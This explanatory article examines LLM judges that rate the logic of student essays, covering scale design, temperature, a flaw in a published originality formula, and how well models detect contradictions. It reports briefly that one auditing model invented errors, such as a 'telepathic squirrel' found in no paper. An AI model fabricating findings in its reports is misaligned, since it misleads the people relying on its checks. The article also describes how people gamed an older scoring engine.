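# Judging the logic of essays with a language model, and why fluency is left out

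## Background: language models as essay graders

Automated essay scoring means having a computer score an essay, normally with a result close to what a trained human reader would give. Programs have done this since the 1960s. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly tried using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn from very large collections of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies that compared LLM scores with human ones. Three dated from 2023, 31 from 2024, and 31 from the first eight months of 2025.

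Essay scores usually cover the overall quality of the writing, or a list of traits such as content, organisation and grammar. In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM to rate only the logic of student essays, as one step in a larger method for measuring their originality. They told the model to disregard fluency and style, and to rate whether each essay contradicted itself and whether its reasons supported its claims.

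### What an LLM judge is

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a text against stated criteria. To grade an essay, a user chooses a model, writes a prompt that names the criteria and the scale, adds the essay, and receives a score. The user does not need to train the model on essays that people have already marked.

The prompt can be very short. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used one that did little more than tell the model it was an expert grader and ask for an overall mark from 1 to 6. A longer version added the full rubric, which describes what an essay must do to earn each mark. They measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders always match and about 0 when they match no more often than chance, and which counts large misses more heavily than small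 ones. With their best performer, an older open model from Meta called Llama 3.1 70B, the rubric raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave a single overall mark, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 when the model marked six separate traits. Agreement varied widely across the studies that Li and colleagues gathered, from 0.00 to 0.97.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of language-model judge. A judge may evaluate one text at a time or compare several, with or without a reference answer, and may return an explanation or suggestions along with its verdict. A judge of essay logic typically evaluates one essay without a reference answer and returns a number.

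Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4*, offer a fuller example from early in the LLM period. They had GPT-4 rate answers that people had written in five minutes for the Duolingo English Test. The prompt contained a description of the task, a six-level rubric, guidelines on wording, six sample answers that an expert had already assessed, the test question, and finally the answer itself. GPT-4's ratings reached a kappa of about 0.8 with human ratings, compared with 0.39 for a statistical model built on older measures, such as how many words neighbouring sentences share. But "coherence" in this study included flow, linking words and the damage done by bad grammar, so a good score for it is quite different from a good score for logic. GPT-4 also mentioned spelling in 43% of its explanations when its rating differed from the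 human one, and in 30% when the two ratings matched.

A language model judge's ratings depend on the choice of model as well as the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested every combination of ten recent models, three prompts and four rating scales on rating the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. On average, the judges came within 0.11 points of the human ratings on a seven-point scale. Yet changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, and the choice of model made the most difference. The sentences were also far simpler than the arguments in an essay.

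The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) of an LLM's output. The LLM produces one token at a time, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token before the software picks one. Above temperature zero, the software makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At zero, it should always take the most likely token. Suppose a judge must answer "good", "fair" or "poor", and the model gives these probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1, the answer will be "good" about six times in ten. At any other temperature T above zero, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero, the probability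 of "good" approaches 100%.

Temperature can greatly affect how much a real judge's scores vary. In an experiment from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread (standard deviation) of an item's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, although the average scores ranked the items about equally well at all three. Researchers who want repeatable scores therefore tend to choose temperature 0. Kucia and colleagues did so, and *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used it for everything except a test of output format. Verdicts can still change at temperature 0, however. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini,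 but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of rounding and batching on the provider's servers. Inoshita and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate their essays.

### From word counts to prompts

The first essay-scoring program, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade of 1966, used features that a computer could count, such as the number of words, sentence length and punctuation. It added these together, weighting each so that the totals matched human readers' marks as closely as possible. Later systems used the same method with more features of vocabulary and syntax. The best known is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*). From about 2016, neural networks made it possible to find useful features automatically,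 but they still had to be trained on human-marked essays. Prompted LLMs can grade without this training, and building a grader with them takes much less expertise.

Word counts served as a proxy for essay quality, so writers could try to raise their scores without writing better essays. ETS tested this itself in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2002) by inviting people who knew about writing and language to fool the system. The 27 participants ranged from students to linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote 63 essays on GRE topics, some designed to score higher than they deserved and some lower. Two trained human readers then marked every essay without knowing the writer's aim.

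Writers could easily inflate their e-rater scores. Of the 30 essays whose writers expected e-rater to be too generous, 26 got a higher mark from the program than from human readers, three of them by three points or more on a six-point scale. The most effective trick was to write some paragraphs and repeat them. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic, provided they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, notes that some essays with whole paragraphs repeated earned e-rater's top mark and very low marks from people. Writers who tried to make e-rater too harsh succeeded less often, in 10 of 24 attempts.

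The construct of a test is the ability or property that its score is supposed to measure. In a spelling dictation the construct is spelling, but if the examiner mumbles, the marks will partly reflect good hearing. E-rater's construct was writing ability, but repeating a paragraph raised the score without showing any more of that ability. This is a systematic error, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish it from random error, which makes the same procedure give different results on different occasions, as when the scale's reading changes each time the same person steps on it. Setting an LLM judge's temperature to zero can reduce random error but not systematic error.

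Powers and colleagues also reported correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls). A high r does not show that two graders are equally strict. If one teacher gives three essays 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, r is 1, even though the second teacher always marks two points higher. In the e-rater study, r was .82 between the two human readers, but only .42 and .37 between e-rater and each reader.

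Those low figures come from essays that people wrote to cause trouble for the scoring program. On ordinary GRE essays, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a later e-rater did about as well as a second human reader. For essays giving an opinion on an issue, the correlation was .79 between e-rater and a reader, and .74 between two readers. This is probably because form and content usually go together. Students who can build a complex sentence can often build an argument too, so a program that measures only the sentences will look accurate until someone tests it on essays where one is good and the other is poor.

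Averages can also hide a systematic error. To compare averages, researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If two classes average 60 and 65 and marks within each class have a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) compared e-rater with human readers on more than 750,000 responses. On issue essays, the standardised difference was a negligible 0.01 overall, but for test takers from China it was 0.60, with e-rater giving the higher marks. Partly for this reason, ETS decided to count the human mark and use e-rater only to check it. If the two differed by more than half a point, a second person read the essay.

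ETS fixed the specific weaknesses it had found. Later versions of e-rater flag heavy repetition and pass the essay to human readers, as Powers and colleagues noted in a 2014 summary of their study. The general weakness was harder to fix. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program built to show that incoherent prose could earn high scores from several commercial engines if it contained the right proxies. ETS researchers then developed a detector for that program's output. Detectors of this kind catch known tricks, but the engine still can't follow an argument. In its 2013 statement, NCTE put logic first in a list of things that computers could not judge.

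### The parts of an argument

To rate an essay's logic, a grader needs some account of the essay's parts. Inoshita and colleagues divide it into five kinds of element: claims, which are the conclusions readers should come to accept; reasons, which support claims; evidence, which backs reasons; counterarguments, which oppose claims; and rebuttals, which answer counterarguments. For example, a writer might claim that a town should close its centre to cars, and give as a reason that traffic fumes make people ill. The evidence is that the local clinic saw fewer asthma attacks during a month's trial closure. Shopkeepers may object that they will lose customers, which is a counterargument, and the writer's rebuttal is that most customers already come on foot or by bus.

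The five-part scheme simplifies a six-part model by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, made up of claim, grounds, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. Grounds are the facts a person argues from. A warrant is the general rule that connects those facts to the claim, here something like "a town should remove avoidable causes of illness", and backing is whatever supports the rule. A qualifier, such as "probably", shows how strongly the writer holds the claim. Inoshita and colleagues fold warrant and backing into reasons and drop the qualifier, arguing that this suits classrooms better and lets an LLM pick out the parts more consistently. They also use "rebuttal" to mean the writer's reply to an objection, whereas Toulmin used it for a circumstance in which the claim would fail, such as the closure merely pushing traffic into the next street.

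The simplified scheme has no separate place for the warrant, so it doesn't prompt a grader to check whether the warrant is present or true. This matters because writers often leave the warrant unstated, thinking it obvious. The five parts still direct attention to what the essay argues, and none of them concerns sentence length or vocabulary, the features that e-rater's challengers exploited.

To stop e-rater from rewarding complex sentences, its engineers would have had to rebuild the scoring formula, whereas someone using an LLM judge can add one line to the prompt. Inoshita and colleagues did this when they excluded fluency so that smooth machine-written prose would earn no advantage. But the model still processes the whole essay, and the score alone does not show whether it graded the reasoning without being influenced by the prose.

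## How the three-level rating works

Inoshita and colleagues rate an essay's logic to keep original but illogical essays from getting a high score for originality. They call the model twice for each essay, once for coherence and once for validity. Coherence here means that the essay's claims, reasons and evidence don't contradict each other. Validity means that the reasons support the claims and the evidence backs the reasons.

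### Two calls and six criteria

In the coherence call, the model checks for contradictions between claims and reasons, between reasons and evidence, and between one claim and another. It returns 1.0 if there are none, 0.5 if there are partial contradictions, and 0.0 if there are serious ones.

In the validity call, the model checks whether the reasons logically support the claims, whether the evidence suitably supports the reasons, and whether the essay contains logical leaps or fallacies. A logical leap is a step from reason to claim that needs a premise the essay neither states nor makes obvious. A fallacy is a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as attacking an opponent's character instead of their argument. A score of 1.0 means the argument is valid, 0.5 means it has partial problems, and 0.0 means it has serious defects. Both prompts include an instruction not to evaluate fluency or style.

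The quality score, Q, is the average of the two ratings:

Q = 0.5 × coherence + 0.5 × validity

The two ratings can combine in nine ways, but Q can take only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A Q of 0.5 is the hardest to interpret, because it can come from 0.5 on both ratings or from 1.0 on one and 0.0 on the other. For example, an essay might argue for closing a town centre to cars only because the mayor owns a bicycle. It doesn't contradict itself, so it gets 1.0 for coherence, but its reason doesn't support its claim, so it gets 0.0 for validity. An essay with small faults of both kinds would get the same Q, so a teacher giving feedback would want to see both ratings.

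The paper describes the two rating prompts but does not print them in full, so anyone repeating the procedure has to settle details such as where "partial" ends and "serious" begins, and how to combine three criteria into one rating. If an essay's evidence is sound but its main claim does not follow from any of its reasons, a model could give 0.5 because most of the argument is fine, or 0.0 because the one failure is serious.

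The published algorithm gives the judge the whole essay. The model has already extracted the parts of the argument, from claims to rebuttals, but the algorithm uses these only to measure originality. Giving the judge the extracted parts instead might have removed much of the essay's style before the rating, but it would also have made the rating depend on the extraction. If the model had missed a reason or tidied up a confused claim, the judge would have rated a different argument from the student's. Using the whole essay avoids that risk, but leaves the instruction as the only means of keeping fluency out of the rating.

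### A worked example

The short essay below is an invented example. Its ratings are one reasonable way to apply the criteria, not a model's output.

> The city should close its centre to most private cars. Traffic makes the centre unpleasantly loud. When the council closed the main street for a week in May, noise there fell by half. Nobody needs a car to get into the centre, because buses run every ten minutes. Disabled drivers should get permits, since some of them cannot use a bus. The shops would also earn more if the streets were quieter.

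Coherence comes first, starting with whether the claims fit the reasons. The essay claims that nobody needs a car to reach the centre, but its reason for the permits is that some disabled drivers cannot use a bus and so do need a car. The reasons and evidence are consistent, since the fall in noise fits the reason that traffic is loud. The only conflict among the claims is the same one, between "nobody needs a car" and the proposal for permits. The writer could fix it by changing "nobody" to "few people" while barely weakening the case for closing the centre, so the contradiction is partial and coherence is 0.5.

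As for validity, noise and frequent buses are both relevant reasons for closing the centre. The measurement in May supports the point about noise, though a longer trial would be better evidence. The last sentence is a logical leap from quieter streets to higher earnings. It assumes that quiet attracts shoppers and that they spend more than the drivers who stay away. The essay doesn't say so, and it isn't obvious. But the main claim can stand without this sentence, so the problem is partial and validity is also 0.5. Q is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

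Another judge might see the contradiction as serious, because the writer uses "nobody needs a car" to support the whole plan. Coherence would then be 0.0 and Q would be 0.25. A third might read "nobody" as ordinary exaggeration and rate coherence 1.0, which would make Q 0.75, so a disagreement about one word can change Q by half of its range.

### What three levels gain and lose

A three-level scale is attractive mainly because its designer can describe every level in words. These descriptions are called anchors. Most people could explain the difference between no contradiction, a minor one and a serious one, but nobody could explain the difference between a coherence of 63 and a coherence of 64. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, has three levels for whether a chatbot used a memory well: failure, partial success and success. It has five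 levels for two kinds of harmful behaviour, where degrees of severity matter more. By that reasoning, three levels would suit the question of whether an essay contradicts itself, although three-level scales with labels such as "partial" or "serious" already grade severity.

The middle level is a common source of disagreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses the same scale to rate reports written by AI research tools, giving 1, 0.5 or 0 for each criterion that a report satisfies, partly satisfies or fails. Agreement between LLM judges and human experts was only 0.53 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect (macro F1, which averages accuracy across the possible verdicts). When the researchers counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied", agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, and they concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the rise, though, comes simply from having fewer levels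 to disagree about. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two.

Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement on the three-level scale by about three points, while having an LLM expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 19 points. For the logic ratings, an example or two of a partial contradiction might therefore help more than a longer definition.

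Removing the middle level does not make judges equally strict. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict, met or unmet, in 78.5% of cases. In three quarters of the other cases, Gemini was more lenient.

LLM judges also tend to overuse the middle of a scale. *MADRAG* (2026) examined this in essays that at least one human rater had given the highest or lowest possible mark for some trait. The simpler LLM graders missed these marks by more than 1.5 points on average, scoring too close to the middle. A system that combined retrieved material with a debate between several LLM agents reduced the error to about one point. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found the same pattern, and examines it in clinical scoring, where mistakes at either end of the scale can do patients the most harm.

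A three-level scale has only one middle level, 0.5, and most of the student essays probably received it for validity. In the published figures, their validity ratings averaged about 0.50, and Q had a standard deviation of only 0.14. Q would normally have varied more if many essays had received 0.0 or 1.0 for validity. Ratings can also cluster near the top of a scale, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found when judges rated chatbot answers. The answers that GPT-4 preferred often got more than 8 out of 10, but the ones it rejected scored only slightly lower.

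Ties are more common when ratings crowd onto a few values and when the scale is short. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) point out that with K levels, two texts picked at random will tie at least 1/K of the time, even if the judge uses all the levels equally. At least a third of pairs will therefore tie on coherence or validity alone, which have three levels each, and at least a fifth will tie on Q, which has five values. If nearly all the essays fall on just two of Q's values, about half the pairs or more will tie.

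Gondara and colleagues had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers, about four per question, on several scales. When the models could only accept or reject, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of questions. Ties fell to 60–66% of questions with a 1-to-5 scale and 40–47% with a 0-to-100 scale. The models mostly chose multiples of five on the 0-to-100 scale, so its 101 values gave only as much detail as 7 to 12 equally used levels would, compared with three or four for the 1-to-5 scale.

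Ties are a nuisance when a teacher wants to rank a class by logic, but they do no harm when a student only wants to know whether an essay contradicts itself.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a three-level scale. Seven models rated chatbot replies for coherence, which here is about whether a reply follows on from the conversation. The researchers estimated each judge's reliability, the share of the variation in measured quality that reflects real differences between replies rather than measurement error. Reliability ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 with three levels, above the 0.7 usually considered acceptable, and rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 with five.

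Going from five levels to seven helped less. Reliability for coherence rose slightly further for six of the seven judges and fell for the other, while reliability for naturalness fell for several. The seven-level scale also made some judges more sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt, such as typos. For GPT-4o's coherence ratings, the measure of this sensitivity rose from 0.09 with five levels to 0.31 with seven.

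Reliable ratings can still differ from human ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100, where 1 is perfect. A longer scale did not reliably bring the models closer to people. But the raters could use fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the scale more than the number of levels. Agreement was much lower on summaries and open-ended answers, which are closer to essays than most of the other material. For summaries it was 0.582 even on the best scale.

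Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied another drawback of short scales in *TrustJudge*. They asked models to score two answers separately, then compare them directly, and counted how often the results conflicted. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and a scale from 1 to 5, the results conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. They blamed much of this on lost detail, as when a judge gives two answers 4 points each but clearly prefers one of them. Scales of 10 and 100 points produced fewer conflicts. Part of that improvement follows from how they defined a conflict, since they included equal scores whenever the direct comparison had a winner, and longer scales produce fewer equal scores. They did not test a three-level scale, but it should lose even more detail.

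Their remedy, which cut the conflicts to 14.89%, is to use a 100-point scale and average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The averaging also works on a short scale, so the judge can keep its three anchors. Suppose that for one essay the model gives a coherence score of 0.5 a probability of 55%, 1.0 a probability of 40% and 0.0 a probability of 5%. At temperature 0 the answer is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1.0 = 0.675. For a second essay, the probabilities of 1.0 and 0.0 are swapped. The answer is still 0.5, but the average is 0.325, so the averages separate two essays that would otherwise tie.

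*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this kind of averaging with five levels. In its test on health questions, five levels scored slightly better than seven (0.263 versus 0.254). The method requires a model whose provider reveals the probabilities.

None of these experiments rated the logic of student essays. The closest evidence suggests that five well-described levels would work better than three for that task. Anyone who prefers to keep three could recover some of the lost detail by averaging ratings.

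### What happens when Q multiplies originality

In the full procedure, Q adjusts a score for originality. That score has four parts: how unusual the argument's structure is, how unusual its claims are, how unusual its evidence is, and how deeply the writer develops the argument and answers objections. Inoshita and colleagues convert each part to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which an essay lies above or below the average of the collection. They then average the four. An essay of average originality gets about 0, and a less original one gets a negative number. The last step is a multiplication:

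final score = originality × Q

According to the paper, multiplying by Q ensures that an essay with serious logical flaws gets a low final score however original it is. For original essays, the multiplication does lower the score. The paper's example of a highly original essay has a final score of 1.41 and a Q of 0.75, so its originality before the multiplication was 1.41 / 0.75 = 1.88. With a Q of 0.5, its final score would have been 0.94, and with a Q of 0, it would have been 0.

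For unoriginal essays, by contrast, worse logic raises the final score. The paper's example of an unoriginal essay has a final score of −1.23 with a perfect Q of 1. If the essay had contradicted itself badly and its reasons had supported nothing, but its originality had stayed the same, Q would be 0 and the final score would rise to 0. That is about average, since the students' essays had a mean of −0.015 and the AI-written ones −0.001. With a Q of 0.5, the score would be −0.62. These results are arithmetic on the published formula and examples, not the outcome of a new experiment, but the same effect holds for any essay of below-average originality.

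A Q of nearly 1 leaves a negative score almost unchanged, and only a low Q would bring it closer to zero. The high Q of AI-written essays therefore didn't even partly make up for their low originality, although the paper's discussion of its results suggests it did.

The final scores of the AI essays also varied more than those of the students' essays, with standard deviations of 0.534 and 0.345. The paper attributes this to how the AI essays were generated, but the multiplication by Q offers a simpler explanation. The average Q was about 1.00 for the AI essays and 0.61 for the students' essays, so the multiplication shrank the students' scores much more. Dividing each standard deviation by the average Q gives roughly 0.54 and 0.57, which suggests that originality varied about equally in both groups before the multiplication.

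The problem arises because multiplying a score by a number between 0 and 1 moves it towards zero, which here is the average. A simple fix is to make all the originality scores positive first, for example by adding 3 to each. Adding 3 works as long as no essay scores below −3. The table shows the results of each method for the paper's two examples at different values of Q.

| Essay | Method | Q = 1 | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0 |
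|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1.88) | Published formula | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Unoriginal (−1.23) | Published formula | −1.23 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Original (1.88) | Add 3, then multiply | 4.88 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Unoriginal (−1.23) | Add 3, then multiply | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0 |

With the repair, worse logic lowers both scores, and 0 is the lowest possible score instead of the average. But the choice of 3 is arbitrary, and a larger number would make Q count more relative to originality. Percentiles avoid that choice. An essay more original than 90% of the collection would start with 0.9, and a Q of 0.5 would reduce this to 0.45. The same Q would reduce the score of an essay more original than only 10% from 0.1 to 0.05.

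## Coherence: what counts as a contradiction

Coherence makes up half of Q. Inoshita and colleagues use the word only for the absence of contradictions, not in its usual sense of writing that is connected and easy to follow. An essay can change topics repeatedly without any linking words and still score 1.0 if its statements don't conflict.

### Coherence, cohesion and organisation

In 1980 the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed three conditions for a coherent text, and *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) adopted them as a basis for automatic scoring. Cohesion means that the sentences have formal links, such as pronouns that refer back and connecting words like "however". Consistency means that no sentence conflicts logically with those before it. Relevance means that the sentences bear on the topic and on one another. Inoshita and colleagues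 use "coherence" to mean roughly what Reinhart calls consistency.

A text can have either cohesion or consistency without the other. "Cars fill the centre with fumes. Therefore its air is perfectly clean, and this is why we should ban them" has plenty of links but contradicts itself. "Cars are noisy. Fumes damage lungs. The centre should close to traffic" has no linking words and no contradiction. *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), which compared essays by people and by ChatGPT, found that essays with more linking words tended to get lower ratings for logical coherence. The paper suggests this may be because ChatGPT separated its arguments by paragraph and so needed fewer such words.

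Organisation is also separate from coherence in the narrow sense. Shuffling an essay's paragraphs makes it harder to follow, but the writer still makes the same statements, so its coherence should not change.

Other researchers have given their judges broader definitions of coherence. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a model scored 960 answers for coherence, defined as intelligibility, "grammatical readability", connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. Contradictions were one of several faults that could lower the score. Naismith and colleagues, in their 2023 test of GPT-4, described coherence in terms of clarity, flow, structure and effect on the reader, and did not list contradictions.

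| Definition | Contradictions | Links or organisation | Grammar or readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Reinhart's three conditions | Yes | Yes | No |
| *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naismith and colleagues | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

Under the last two definitions, a judge can mark an essay down for bad grammar and still follow its instructions. In the study by Naismith and colleagues, one answer about learning about other cultures through books and films breaks off in the middle of a word. GPT-4 and a human expert both gave it 3 out of 6 and cited language errors. But its statements don't conflict, so a judge looking only for contradictions should give it 1.0.

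The narrow definition also has a gap, because none of Inoshita and colleagues' three checks compares one reason with another. A writer could argue that closing the centre to cars will make it quiet because drivers will stay at home, and that it will help the shops because the same drivers will come in on foot. Each reason supports the closure, but they can't both be true.

### Hard cases

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) count a statement as contradicting a story if everything else that is true in the story implies that the statement is false. This definition also suits essays, where the relevant statements are those the writer puts forward as true. It covers conflicts that appear only when three or more statements are combined. For example, "every shop in the centre will gain", "the bakery is in the centre" and "the bakery will lose trade" can't all be true,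 although any two of them can.

The published criteria for rating essays do not settle the cases below, but this definition suggests an answer to each.

A conceded counterargument can look like a contradiction. Suppose an essay in favour of closing the centre includes the words "shopkeepers will lose customers". If the writer introduces them with "some people say that", they only report an objection, and coherence should be 1.0. The score should be the same if the writer accepts the loss but argues that clean air matters more, since a plan can have a drawback and still be worthwhile. But if the writer accepts the loss and elsewhere promises the shops more customers, the essay contradicts itself. The judge should then return 0.5 if the shops are a side issue and 0.0 if the whole case depends on them.

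A judge needs the context to tell these situations apart. Ahuja and colleagues tried a program that compared the sentences of a story two at a time. It correctly judged whether a story contained a contradiction only 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. It did poorly because many statements that are consistent in the story seem to clash in isolation.

Writers may also qualify a claim as they go. If an essay proposes a car-free centre and later allows deliveries before eight in the morning, most readers will take the deliveries as an exception, and coherence should be 1.0. If the same essay insists throughout that no vehicle may ever enter for any reason, coherence should be 0.5. Judges sometimes misread such qualifications. In one story, a character who "will not try any suit more than once" tries several suits, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction.

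Some claims conflict only because of a fact the essay leaves out. A writer might propose that a town run on solar panels alone, with no batteries or outside supply, and keep its street lights on all night. Everyone knows the sun doesn't shine at night, so a judge should treat this as a contradiction, and as a serious one if the plan depends on both claims. Ahuja and colleagues likewise allow for the beliefs readers bring to a story. But if the missing fact is obscure, such as the route of a particular bus, ordinary readers would see no conflict and the judge should return 1.0.

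A false statement is a contradiction only if it conflicts with something else in the essay. An essay that places Paris in Germany, for example, contradicts itself only if it also implies that Paris is elsewhere. Researchers differ on whether to count factual errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used a dataset with eight types of self-contradiction, including disagreement with facts about the world. The coherence prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* excludes factual accuracy from the score. Excluding it makes more sense for essays, because otherwise the coherence rating would partly measure general knowledge.

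The distance between two statements should not affect the rating. If the opening paragraph says that buses reach every suburb and the last one says that half the suburbs have no bus, the contradiction is as bad as it would be in adjacent sentences. It is easier to miss, though, at least for people. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research in which readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. Most of the models in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) did as well or slightly better when two conflicting documents were far apart in the input, but they had much more trouble with contradictions inside a single document.

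Finally, an essay can be consistent because it says so little. A student who only repeats in different words that cars should leave the centre has contradicted nothing and should get 1.0 for coherence. Validity should be 0.0 because the essay offers no reasons, so Q is 0.5, not far below the students' average of 0.61. An essay that makes more statements has more chances to contradict itself, since n statements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three statements form 3 pairs, while 20 form 190. Before praising an essay's coherence, a teacher should therefore look at how many claims and reasons it contains, which the procedure already counts when it extracts the parts of the argument.

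### How well models find contradictions

Tan and colleagues tested models on 891 documents of about essay length, averaging about 38 sentences. Roughly half contained one planted contradiction. They asked each model whether a document contradicted itself and, if so, which sentences conflicted. GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents, but also 40% of the consistent ones. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents, so it sometimes flagged a document correctly without identifying the planted contradiction.

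When the researchers told GPT-4o to review its answer and keep it only if very confident, false alarms fell to 14%, but hits also fell, to 67%. The same step was much less useful with a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, whose hits fell from 62% to 27%.

False alarms make up a larger share of flags when contradictions are rare. If 20 essays in a batch of 100 contradict themselves, GPT-4o at its original rates would flag about 15 essays correctly and 32 falsely. With the review step, it would flag about 13 correctly and 12 falsely.

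Ahuja and colleagues inserted contradictions into short stories and mixed them with unaltered ones. The stories averaged 731 words. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 76% of them correctly, the same share as a group of undergraduates studying English. When the students reported a contradiction, they were right more often than the model, but they missed more contradictions. On stories averaging about 2,700 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, classified only 61% correctly.

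Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. On the shorter stories, o1 scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), reasoning models were hardly better than ordinary ones at rating consistent stories above inconsistent ones, and they sometimes mistook consistent details for contradictions.

Models miss far more contradictions in long documents. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made 1,164 altered copies of 257 AI research papers, each with one planted contradiction, and had several systems write peer reviews of them. Their own system used Claude Sonnet 4 to read each paper in three passes. With four reviews per paper, at least one review pointed out the contradiction in 73% of cases where it affected a main claim, and in 41% of all cases. Three systems built on OpenAI's GPT models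 caught about 6%. When the researchers put Claude into the simplest of these, its rate rose to 16%, so the choice of model explains part of the difference. All the systems were writing general reviews, and might have found more contradictions if told to look for them.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in each of 16 collections of software documentation. One agent running on Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of them, and eight agents sharing notes found 57.5%. The scoring did not penalise false reports, so an agent could report many doubtful pairs without lowering its score.

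Models do much better when they have less text to search. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models did poorly with whole biomedical papers. Given only the relevant sections, they found nearly all the contradictions that a human evaluator had identified, and some that the evaluator had missed. *C2-Faith* (2026) used step-by-step mathematical reasoning with one step made illogical, and all three judges caught 79.8% of the faults.

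Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors, including reversals of meaning, in 150 academic papers for *When Auditors Fabricate*. Their model found half the errors when it checked one paper at a time, but only 2.8% when it checked papers in large batches. It also invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of the papers. Teachers should therefore have a model rate essays one at a time, as Inoshita and colleagues did.

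Natural contradictions may be harder to find than planted ones, which can disturb the flow of a passage. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions from Teo and colleagues did not follow smoothly from the surrounding text. The researchers also tested their system on 211 papers withdrawn because of various real errors. It identified a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of them, and exactly the same problem in 16%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) looked for natural contradictions in privacy policies and checked the models' reports by hand. No genuine contradiction turned up with every model and prompt.

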